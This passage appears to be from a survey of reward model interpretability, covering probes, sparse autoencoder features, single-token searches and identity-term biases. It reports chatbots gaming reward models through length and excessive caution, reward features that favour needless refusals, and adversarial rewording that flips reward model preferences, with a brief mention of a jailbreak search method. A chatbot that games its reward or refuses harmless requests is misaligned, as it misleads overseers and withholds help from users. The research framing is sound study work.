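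Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each to train a chatbot. Scores on the hard version of MRMBench correlated with the chatbots' win rates at more than 0.8 on every quality and at 0.89 overall, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench. This supports MRMBench as a general measure of how good a reward model is, at least among models trained by the same recipe. It doesn't show that each probe measures the quality it is named after, since more preference data probably improves all the probe scores and win rates together. A stricter test would check whether the harmlessness probe predicts harmlessness better than the verbosity probe does.

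### Distance to cluster centres

Huo and colleagues wanted to know not only which qualities a reward model encodes but also which ones it relies on for a given answer. They group labelled answers by class, such as harmful and harmless, and compute the centre of each group's hidden states. For a new answer with hidden state h, they measure the distance to each centre c:

d = ‖h − c‖

They interpret a small distance to either harmlessness centre as a sign that the reward depends on harmlessness. Their example is the prompt "How to make a pipe bomb?", whose hidden state is close to these centres.

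The formula cannot support this interpretation because it doesn't contain w. Suppose again that a hidden state has one entry for accuracy and one for length, and that w = (0, 1.5). Let the centre of the accurate answers be (1, 0.5). A new answer at (1, 0.5) has a distance of zero, so by this method its reward depends on accuracy, but its reward actually comes entirely from length. Changing w would change what the score rewards and leave every distance the same.

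The distances probably reflect subject matter instead. The harmlessness centres come from a dataset about dangerous requests, and the centres for the other five qualities come from HelpSteer. A question about bombs resembles the first dataset whether or not the score depends on harm.

Huo and colleagues also used the distances to filter answers during reinforcement learning. They discarded answers more than 140 units from every centre because they considered the reward less trustworthy there. The resulting chatbot had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% without the filter and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. In a further test, they used a single centre per quality, which ignores the preference labels. The win rate was 63.0%, almost the same as the 63.5% with two centres. The filter therefore seems to work by detecting unfamiliar answers, and knowing which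 value an answer involves adds very little.

### Preferences in frozen language models

We can test more directly what preference training adds by probing for the preference itself in a model that has never had reward training. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, did this with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that passes each token through its layers four times. The probe computes v · (h_chosen − h_rejected) for pairs from HH-RLHF and counts a pair as correct if the result is positive. It was right on 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs. Always picking the longer answer was right on 51.8%, so the probe picks up more than length, though its accuracy is only 11.5 points above chance.

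A small nonlinear network that scored each answer separately reached 64.9%. Another that read both answers together reached 65.6%, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points. Reward models score answers one at a time, so they would miss any preference that exists only in the comparison. Kirin's result doesn't settle whether reading both answers together helps, but it suggests that such networks lose little by scoring them separately.

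Kirin's first version had reported 95.2% for a nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. Both figures were wrong, for reasons that could affect any probe of preference pairs:

- The evaluator always saw the preferred answer first in testing, and it had learned to favour the first position. Under that procedure a rerun scored 94.9%, but swapping the answers cut this to 19.2%. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%.
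- Each pair supplied the linear probe with two examples, the difference between the hidden states and its negative. A random split put many of these mirror images on opposite sides, so the probe was tested on its own training data.

A second version fixed both errors but cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two answers differ. This made the two conversations identical in 649 of the 8,000 pairs. The scoring rule counted each of these pairs as a mistake, which lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 56.5%.

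There is no clean comparison with reward models trained on the same pairs. Kirin's first version reported accuracies of 72% to 75% for such models, but Kirin has withdrawn the comparison. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that a linear reward model reached 66% on Anthropic's data, compared with 62% for a fully trained GPT-2. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so this shows only that training the whole network does not guarantee an advantage.

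Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, using models that judge text about images. They trained a linear head on a frozen model, then trained the whole model on the same 15,000 curated preference pairs. Full training raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. It had no advantage when the rejected answer was a copy of the chosen one with an error introduced, such as a red fence described as blue. The frozen model evidently encodes such facts already. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, and full training may help the model learn which differences matter.

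The same experiments show how much a head depends on the pairs used to fit it. When the chosen captions came from people and the rejected ones from a model, the head scored 36%, below chance. It had probably learned to recognise whether a person or a model wrote the caption. Two heads trained on different halves of the edited captions scored the same on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

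Preference training may also change where the information is. In frozen models, Li, Fan and colleagues found that the best layer for a linear head was between 4 and 12 layers below the top, and that a head on the last layer did 3 to 7 points worse. In two trained reward models, Huo and colleagues found that the last layer was the best of the four they tried. Training a reward model seems to bring the preference to the last layer, where the head can use it, which fits the finding that Skywork's score forms late.

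Other kinds of preference training can make preferences harder to read. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) probed three small chatbots before and after training them with six algorithms. KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected answers easier to separate, and PPO and SimPO had little effect. DPO and ORPO made the answers harder to separate in two of the three model families. ORPO may have damaged the models more generally, because Llama's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. But with DPO, Llama's score rose slightly, to 6.45, so a chatbot's preferences can become harder to decode without its behavior getting worse. The probes used the same mirrored examples as Kirin's first version, and their absolute accuracies would be inflated if one half of a pair was in the training set and the other in the test set.

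### Hidden states as a training signal

If hidden states contain information about preferences that the score leaves out, using them directly should produce better chatbots. Li, Fu and Guo did get better chatbots when they smoothed rewards among answers with similar hidden states. Their method reversed the order of only about 6% of answer pairs. It helped most where the original rewards varied widely within a group of answers, and slightly lowered the average reward where the original rewards varied little.

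Li, Fu and Guo also compared three reward models. The distance between two answers' hidden states correlated with the gap between their rewards at 0.87, 0.86 and 0.71, and the chatbots improved most with the first two. They take the correlation as a measure of how strongly the hidden states encode preferences. But some correlation is inevitable because the reward is computed from the hidden state, so two answers with identical hidden states get identical rewards. The model with the lowest correlation may also simply be a weaker reward model, and three models are too few to tell.

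*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the hidden states of the chatbot being trained. In the chatbot's deeper layers, two answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels. Huang and colleagues added an attention block that feeds these states into the reward head, and updated both the block and the head throughout training. The reward model itself supplied the new labels, marking its highest-scoring answer in each group as chosen and its lowest-scoring answer as rejected.

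With Llama 3 as the chatbot, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs fell from 72.3% to 69.2% because the new block was untrained, then rose to 78.6%. The chatbot's length-adjusted win rate was 34.5%, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training and 31.0% when training updated only the reward head. Replacing the chatbot's hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%.

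The noise result shows that the added states carry information, but not that the information is specific to the chatbot. An ordinary reward head receives only the final token's hidden state, whereas the new block uses every token in the answer. Feeding the reward model's own hidden states through the same block would show how much of the gain comes from using every token.

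## Features found with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. It needs no labels, whereas a linear probe can only test for qualities that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is most active and try to name what those texts have in common. In a reward model, the method can also break the score into one term per feature.

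### Splitting the score

The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, turns a hidden state h into a list of activations, one per feature. In a common design it keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation f_i by that feature's direction d_i and adds up the results:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here c is a learned constant vector. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² over many texts. Only k features can be active at once, so the reconstruction is good only if the directions match patterns that recur across texts. People can recognise many of these patterns.

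Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show what this means for the reward. Substituting the sum into r = w · h + b gives

r = Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · (h − ĥ) + constant

Each feature contributes its activation times its alignment with the reward direction, w · d_i. Only the activation varies between answers. The middle term is what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Suppose each hidden state has two entries, w is (2, 1), and both constants are zero. The dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for a warning about gas, (0, 1) for length and (−0.6, 0.8) for a curt tone. Answer A to the bleach question has the hidden state (1.2, 1.1), which the autoencoder reconstructs as (1, 1) from the first two features. Answer B has the hidden state (−0.6, 0.8), which matches the direction of the curt-tone feature. A scores 3.5 and B scores −0.4, so the gap is 3.9.

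| Term | Alignment | Activation in A | Activation in B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas warning | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Length | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Curt tone | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | | | | 0.5 |

The error in A is (0.2, 0.1), which accounts for 0.5 points. An error of (0.1, −0.2) would be just as large but contribute nothing, because it is at right angles to w. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct hidden states well on average and still miss part of the score. Beigi and colleagues address this by adding the squared error in the reward, (w · h − w · ĥ)², to the training loss.

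The split holds only for the vector that the reward head receives. Many researchers train autoencoders on earlier layers, where later blocks still process each feature, so w · d_i no longer gives the feature's effect on the reward. To measure that effect, they have to change the feature and rerun the rest of the network, as in activation patching.

### Removing features one at a time

In an early study, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 70 million parameters, from the Pythia family of small language models, to write positive text about films. They then trained autoencoders on the layers that had changed most. GPT-4's descriptions of 21 out of 50 features mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the base model.

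This is weak evidence about reward models, because Marks and colleagues studied a network that had received the rewards, hoping it had absorbed them, rather than a reward model. They also point out that the sample texts were all film reviews, so GPT-4 could easily describe a feature for negative opinions as one for negative film reviews. They didn't change any features, so the result is only correlational.

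Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a reward model built from the language model GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. They trained autoencoders, each with 32,000 features, on six of its layers. They used attribution patching on the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps to pick out 300 promising features, then removed these one at a time and recorded the new scores.

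Several of the features that lowered the score responded to the phrase "I don't know", repeated sentences, or parts of web addresses. Removing "I don't know" from one answer raised its score from 4.79 to 6.02. Some of the features that raised the score responded to "Thank you" followed by "No problem!", and others to telling the user "You're right". Riggs and Brinkmann confirmed the effects by editing the text. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the sentence "France's capital is Paris." raised its score, and removing four features took away much of the gain.

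These results are causal, and they concern features that track wording. The training data explain at least one of these features. In a comment on Riggs and Brinkmann's post, a reader counted the pairs in which only one answer contained "https://". People had rejected that answer in 940 pairs and chosen it in 199. For "I don't know", they had rejected the answer containing the phrase in 230 pairs and chosen it in 165. A penalty for web addresses would predict the label correctly in 83% of the "https://" pairs, even though nobody meant to teach the model that links are bad.

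GPT-J was a weak model even at the time. Riggs and Brinkmann also saw features for staying on topic and for correct grammar, but they didn't test these in the same way. Removing the features they did test usually closed only part of the gap between two answers' scores, and the autoencoder for the deepest layer they tried left a large share of the variation unexplained.

### Ranking safety features by contrast

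With tens of thousands of features, researchers need a way to choose which to read. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) rank them by how differently they respond to chosen and rejected answers. They trained reward models from the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on hidden states from three quarters of the way up the network, using general text first and the safety pairs second.

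For each feature, P is its total activation over all chosen answers and N its total over all rejected ones. The contrast score is

s = (P − N) / (P + N + C)

where C is the average of P + N over all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that received a 5. Those more active on chosen answers include features labelled as refusing illegal guidance, protecting personal data and avoiding stereotypes. Those more active on rejected answers include features for insults and for cybercrime.

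Some features' labels don't match their contrast scores. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, has a contrast score of 0.59, so its total activation must be at least 3.9 times as high on chosen answers as on rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, which one would expect in the rejected answers. The rating scale may explain the mismatch, because its top grade covers both unsafe content and refusals. Human raters gave the same grade as GPT-4o for more than 80% of 500 random features, but they used the same scale, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels distinguish unsafe content from refusals.

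Shi and colleagues' examples also suggest that the refusal features respond to the wording of a refusal, whether or not the refusal is warranted. In one example, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one apologises and declines to help with poisoning living beings. The refusal gets the higher safety score, and the example appears under the feature for avoiding stereotypes, although the question has nothing to do with them.

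Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to edit the training data. They gave each pair a safety score. The score is high if the chosen answer activates the safe features more per token, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected answer. They reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's RewardBench accuracy after they reversed 5% of the labels, choosing the pairs by this score or by other methods.

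| How the reversed pairs were chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing only 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered safety to 83.1. Training on the altered pairs caused this drop and left chat intact. This doesn't establish that the 32 features drive the score in the original model, because the experiment used them only to select pairs.

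A simpler selection method might have worked just as well. The safety score divides by the length of the answer, so it probably favours pairs in which a short stock refusal is preferred to a long compliant answer. Reversing those labels would teach a new model to prefer compliance. Selecting pairs by searching for phrases like "I cannot" would show whether the autoencoder adds anything, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

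In the opposite experiment, Shi and colleagues removed the pairs with the lowest safety scores as probable labelling errors. Removing 4% raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. The gain is small, since the smaller model's score ranged from 91.2 to 93.0 when pairs were removed at random. Some of the low-scoring pairs do look mislabelled, such as one in which the chosen answer explains how to misuse someone's personal information. But in another, the chosen answer explains how to make an animated image from a cartoon for personal use, and the rejected answer refuses. That label looks right, and removing pairs like it could make a reward model more tolerant of needless refusals.

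Only one small test has directly measured a feature's effect on the score. Shi and colleagues multiplied by five the activation of feature 3389, which is labelled as refusing harmful activities and discouraging violence. The scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The reward model's scores therefore depend on whatever this feature responds to. If it responds to the phrasing of a refusal, the same intervention would also raise the scores of needless refusals, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

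### Learning a weight for each feature

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside the reward model. They trained it on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using only the last token of each sentence, in the hope of capturing what a sentence conveys and not just its individual words. They then discarded the layers above it and connected a new head directly to the activations:

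r = Σ f_i w_i

A reward model called SARM learns the weights w_i from preference pairs. Its score has no reconstruction error, because information that no active feature carries can't affect the reward. In the version built from an eight-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any answer.

GPT-4o labelled the features after training, using texts that activated them. The table gives six of the labels, with their learned weights and one example text each.

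| GPT-4o's label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | Example of a text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A final answer in a box |
| General advice | +7.6 | A sentence in praise of reusable code |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An invitation to ask more questions |
| Violence and crime | −5.8 | Advice to dispose of a weapon |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | An instruction to delete evidence of hacking |
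| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.9 | A reminder not to get caught |

The signs of the weights are what most people would want, but the positive labels are doubtful. One of the examples, an invitation to ask more questions, is a stock closing line with no ethical content. Another, the sentence about reusable code, also appears word for word among the examples for calculations and programming, so GPT-4o gave different names to two features that respond to the same text. The negative features have more consistent examples, though these features could still reflect the vocabulary of crime more than a judgment about harm. A feature's weight alone doesn't show how much it matters, because its contribution also depends on its activation.

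To test control over the score, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature with the strongest contrast on safety pairs and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of chosen answers to safety prompts rose, while all other scores barely changed. Multiplying w_i must change every score in proportion to f_i, so the experiment's new information is where the feature is active. That information is incomplete because the comparison group combined rejected answers to safety prompts with all answers to other prompts, which could hide a change in the scores of the rejected safety answers.

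A deeper problem is that the dictionary comes from the base model. During reward training, Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed but retrained all the layers below it. The preference loss doesn't require features to keep their old meanings, so the lower layers can learn to activate any feature that raises the scores of chosen answers. They labelled the features after this training, so the labels describe the finished model, but the features may no longer be the clean, separate concepts that the autoencoder was meant to find.

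A reward model can do fairly well without such concepts, as one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons shows. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, and replacing its trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score only to 68.4, still above ArmoRM's 66.5. The trained dictionary helps, but a model can evidently pass most of the information it needs through directions that initially had no meaning. SARM also beat the other models in the paper's table, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3, but scored well below the best model in the benchmark's own results.

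SARM also shows that, with the right training, the first half of a network can judge answers almost as well as the whole. In a version built from a three-billion-parameter model, placing the autoencoder at layer 14 of 28 gave a score of 62.5, compared with 62.9 at layer 28 and 36.2 at layer 7.

### How much the choice of features adds

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a small reward model on top of a frozen language model, using ready-made autoencoders. They selected the 128 features that were active more often on preferred answers than on rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They then projected the hidden state onto the directions of these 256 features and trained a small network to turn the projections into a score. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, the percentage accuracy on three datasets was as follows.

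| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Selecting the directions by preference improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points over choosing them at random. The information that separates good from bad answers is apparently spread so widely through the hidden state that almost any 256 directions capture most of it. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the ones that represent safety or truth.

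Using projections also weakens the link to named features. In the worked example, answer B activates only the curt-tone feature, but its projection onto the gas-warning direction is −0.6 because the two directions are not orthogonal. A projection combines a feature with anything else that has a component along its direction, and the small network then mixes all 256 projections.

Liu and colleagues report that chatbots scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher with the selected directions than with the full hidden state, and suggest that the directions generalize better to new kinds of answers. But all these results concern what can be decoded from a language model, not what a trained reward model uses. Also, for two of the three language models they tried, the autoencoders came from the pretrained version, while the hidden states came from the version tuned as a chatbot.

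SAFER, SARM's safety experiment and SparseRM all select features by how their activity varies with people's preferences. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence does not, in general, determine what changing a feature will do. Ordinary texts show how a network responds to the variation in them, but an intervention can move the hidden state in a direction that occurs in none of them.

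In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the selection method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four combinations of language model and autoencoder, a linear probe on a feature's activation correctly predicted the direction of the effect when the feature was removed in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for a prediction from the gradient. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the final token, so it could not predict the effects of features that were active only on earlier tokens.

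The remedy is easy to apply to reward models, although Guo and colleagues didn't study them. Researchers can rank features by attribution patching before interpreting any of them, as Riggs and Brinkmann had already done.

### Telling a value from its wording

Even a feature that changes the score may stand for something other than its label. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tried to find features for good reasoning by training an autoencoder on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, for answers with high and low rewards. Some features separated the two groups clearly, but so did simpler cues. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the others. A classifier that used only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section reached an AUC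 of 0.70, though with a wide margin of error, and one that used the full text reached 0.84. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one, so 0.5 is chance. SARM's feature for calculations also involves boxed answers, so it may likewise reward finished solutions more than correct ones.

A different difficulty is that features selected and described using examples of a known fault are likely to get labels that match it. Beigi and colleagues collected answers that had exploited a reward through length or excessive caution, and flagged features that contributed far more to the score in those answers than usual. For length they found 22 features, which they grouped as elaboration, restatement, caveats and list-like padding. For caution they found 19, grouped as refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions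 after reading passages from these same faulty answers.

Beigi and colleagues' intervention is more informative. They retrained a chatbot with a penalty on the flagged features, and it refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%. It still refused 91.2% of harmful ones, compared with 89.8% before. The reward for sounding cautious therefore seems at least partly separable from the reward for refusing when refusal is right. However, they analysed a substitute for the original reward model, which they trained to tell the chatbot's answers from those of its untuned predecessor. The substitute's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original scores.

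A more direct test is to change the wording while keeping the substance, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this. In one, GPT-4o repeatedly rewrites the words that most affect the score, without changing the meaning, until the reward model reverses its preference. In another, the researchers add a warning that the better answer may be misleading and a line calling the worse answer helpful and safe. After this change, a reward model that had preferred the right date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence preferred the wrong one. Autoencoder features distinguished the reversed pairs from ordinary ones better than raw hidden states did, and suppressing the most affected features corrected many of the errors. Because the method searches for rewrites that succeed, the results don't show that such reversals are common.

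*SteerRM* (2026) applies the same principle to formatting, using pairs of answers that differ only in style to find the features that respond to it. For safety, a researcher could vary the wording of a refusal separately from whether the refusal is needed. The set would include a harmful request that the chatbot declines once with a stock apology and once in plain words, a harmless request that it declines with the stock apology, and a harmless request that it answers. A feature that represents avoiding harm should be active on both refusals of the harmful request and inactive on the needless refusal. A feature that is active wherever the apology appears represents the apology, and multiplying its activation by five would also reward the needless refusal.

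## Which words reward models score highest on questions of value

Researchers can write only a limited number of the carefully built answer sets needed to separate a value from its wording, but they can score every possible single-token answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, including Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. In their method, exhaustive token search, researchers score every token in a model's vocabulary as the answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sort the tokens by score.

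The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. Because every token is scored, the top-ranked token is the one-token answer with the highest reward for that prompt. A longer answer could score higher, but checking every two-token answer in Gemma 2's vocabulary would require about 66 billion scores. The search also misses words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens.

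The table gives some of the highest and lowest tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt in four of the models.

| Reward model | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | LOVE, felicity, sonder, wonder | rape, Hitler, murderers |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, LOVE, LIFE, CONNECTION | .assertFalse, homosexuals, jihadists |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | LIFE, LOVE, disputed, opinion | opioids, cigarettes, Venezuela |
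| ArmoRM | LOVE, Happiness, LIFE, POSSIBILITY | rape, racism, homophobic |

The first two models come from the same developer, and the difference between them partly follows the difference between their base models. A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

### High scores, low scores and common words

The scores spread out much further at the top than at the bottom. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" scores 4.56, about 7 standard deviations above the average token, while the lowest token is only about 3 below it. All ten distributions are skewed this way, some only slightly. The skew is weak evidence about values, because most tokens are fragments or code that would be bad answers to almost any question.

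A better test uses only words with a clear emotional charge. Christian and colleagues took a list of words that experts had rated from −5 to 5 and measured how steeply the reward score changes with the rating. When the question asked for the "greatest thing", the slope was steeper among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. When it asked for the "worst thing", the slope was steeper among negative words, but in only five models. The researchers compare this to a known effect in people, who attend more to good features when choosing an option and more to bad ones when rejecting it. A simpler explanation is that "murder" and "boredom" are both wrong answers to the "greatest thing" question, so there is little reason to score them differently.

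They also suggest that asking labellers which answer is better, rather than which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to harmful text. The prompt's effect doesn't establish this, and in at least one major dataset, HH-RLHF, labellers for the harmlessness half already picked the more harmful answer.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for emotional charge. The table shows how many of the ten models had a positive and statistically significant effect of frequency.

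| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for emotional charge |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

The paper concludes that the effect of word frequency survives and may be left over from the base model, which learned to predict common words. The effect clearly survives for "worst thing", but much of it disappears for the two positive questions, and their results differ (2 models against 5) although the questions mean nearly the same thing. Rare words may also just be worse answers, since many are technical or ambiguous. Frequency evidently has only a weak influence in some models, because the rare words "felicity" and "sonder" are near the top of the list.

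### Reversing the question

If a reward model applied one consistent ordering of values, the words it scored highest as the best thing ever should score lowest as the worst thing ever. A complete reversal of the list would be absurd, however, because a piece of code is a bad answer to both questions. It helps to split each word's two scores into a part that stays the same when the question changes and a part that flips. Half the sum of the scores measures how suitable the word is as an answer to either question, and half the difference measures how good the thing itself is. Here are some invented scores:

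| Answer | Best thing | Worst thing | Suitability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| murder | −3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| depends | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| setText | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt, but moving it shifts every word equally and leaves both rankings intact.

Christian and colleagues ranked the words both ways. In the ranking by difference, all ten models put words like "joy", "happiness" and "love" at the top and "war", "cancer" and "abuse" at the bottom. (Two models also put "pizza" near the top.) So the models do reverse their scores for words with an obvious value.

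Some words have a high total when their scores as the best thing and the worst thing are added together. Noncommittal answers such as "subjective", "depends" and "impossible" score well on both questions. They are defensible replies to either one, and their scores could reflect training that rewards caution on matters of opinion. More surprisingly, "LOVE" has one of the five highest sums in all three 27-billion-parameter models. It gains more as the best thing than it loses as the worst, which may mean that part of its score is a bonus for being pleasant.

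*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 27 positive and 27 negative wordings of the question, using lists of words that psychologists associate with particular values. It compared reward models built on Llama with those built on Gemma. The family that ranked words about care higher on positive questions ranked them lower on negative ones, as expected if the families differed in values. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked them higher on positive questions also ranked them higher on negative ones. With only positive questions, those three differences would have looked like differences in values.

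### Words for identity groups

When tokens are scored as answers to what the greatest thing ever is, GRM-Llama3.2-3B gives "homosexuals" the second-lowest score, −11.31, which is below "raping" at −10.68. "Blacks" is among the lowest-scoring tokens in GRM-Gemma2-2B. Both nouns are dated and many people find them offensive, which might partly explain their low scores. But Christian and colleagues also used reward models to score 7,530 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

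When a group's name scores low as the greatest thing ever, the model may rate the group as bad, or it may treat any mention of the group as unsuitable. If it rated the group as bad, the name should score comparatively well as the worst thing ever. The published rankings suggest that the model treats the mention as unsuitable, because group names appear among the lowest sums of the two scores in several models but in none of the ten lists of the lowest differences between them. The lowest sums in GRM-Gemma2-2B include "whites" and "Germans" along with "blacks", "Asians" and "jewish", and those in other models include "Republicans" or "Democrats". Each list contains only the 20 most extreme words, so the models could still devalue some groups more mildly.

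Some of this penalty is reasonable. Naming an ethnic group as the worst thing ever is bigotry, and naming one as the greatest can sound like a claim of superiority. But it isn't reasonable to score a group's name below a word for sexual violence. If the same penalty applies in ordinary answers, a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to avoid mentioning these groups, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure.

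Their explanation is that harmlessness training penalises words that often occur in harmful text. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes a history of the same problem in toxicity classifiers, which label text as abusive or not. They often flag harmless text that mentions protected groups because their training data were skewed. The explanation needs an extra step for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss compares two answers to the same prompt. A word's frequency in harmful prompts therefore creates no penalty by itself. The word has to occur more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones. This is plausible, because a chatbot that complies with a request for a racist joke will probably name the group, while one that refuses may not.

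Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in prompts from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in prompts from the helpfulness half. They then trained three small language models on the data with DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. One, GPT-2 large, refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

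To test the cause, the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. Refusals of safe prompts on a general test fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16.0% to 17.2%. On safe questions about identity groups, refusals fell for almost every term.

This supports the explanation, but the filter also made the models less cautious in general. GPT-2 refused 49.2% of unsafe prompts, down from 61.2%. Removing the same number of harmlessness pairs at random would show how much of the drop has to do with identity terms. Counting how often each term appears only in the chosen answer or only in the rejected one would test the mechanism more directly, as a reader's count did for web addresses.

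Such a penalty may have causes other than association with harm. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American Language and that text in this dialect is rare in preference data. A reward model may therefore score unfamiliar text badly even if labellers never rejected it.

Researchers can also test identity terms in full answers. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) puts a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer and compares the scores. Since nothing else changes, any consistent gap comes from the identity statement. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found the equivalent problem in image reward models, where race and gender predict the scores.

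Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model scores three answers to the question of who planted the bomb: the Christian, the Muslim, or unknown. The models had no common pattern. One never scored "unknown" highest, while another tended to favour it. A model that always favours "unknown" will look unbiased on questions like this one, but it will be wrong when the text names the culprit.

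### Are one-word answers a fair test?

Reward models learn mostly from multi-sentence answers, so a single word is unlike almost everything in their training data. The prompt does ask for one word, and the top of each list mostly contains sensible replies, but the scores seem to ignore grammar. GRM-Gemma2-2B scores "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", although only the noun answers the question. The rankings are stable across similar prompts. "Best thing" and "greatest thing" produce highly correlated scores, and the 2026 follow-up got consistent results over its 54 wordings. This suggests the scores are reliable, but it doesn't show that the same preferences govern longer answers.

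Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to find text that bypasses a chatbot's safety training. The method starts from a string such as a row of x's, uses the gradient to guess which token swaps would raise the score, tries them and repeats. Unlike the exhaustive search, it can miss the highest-scoring answer.

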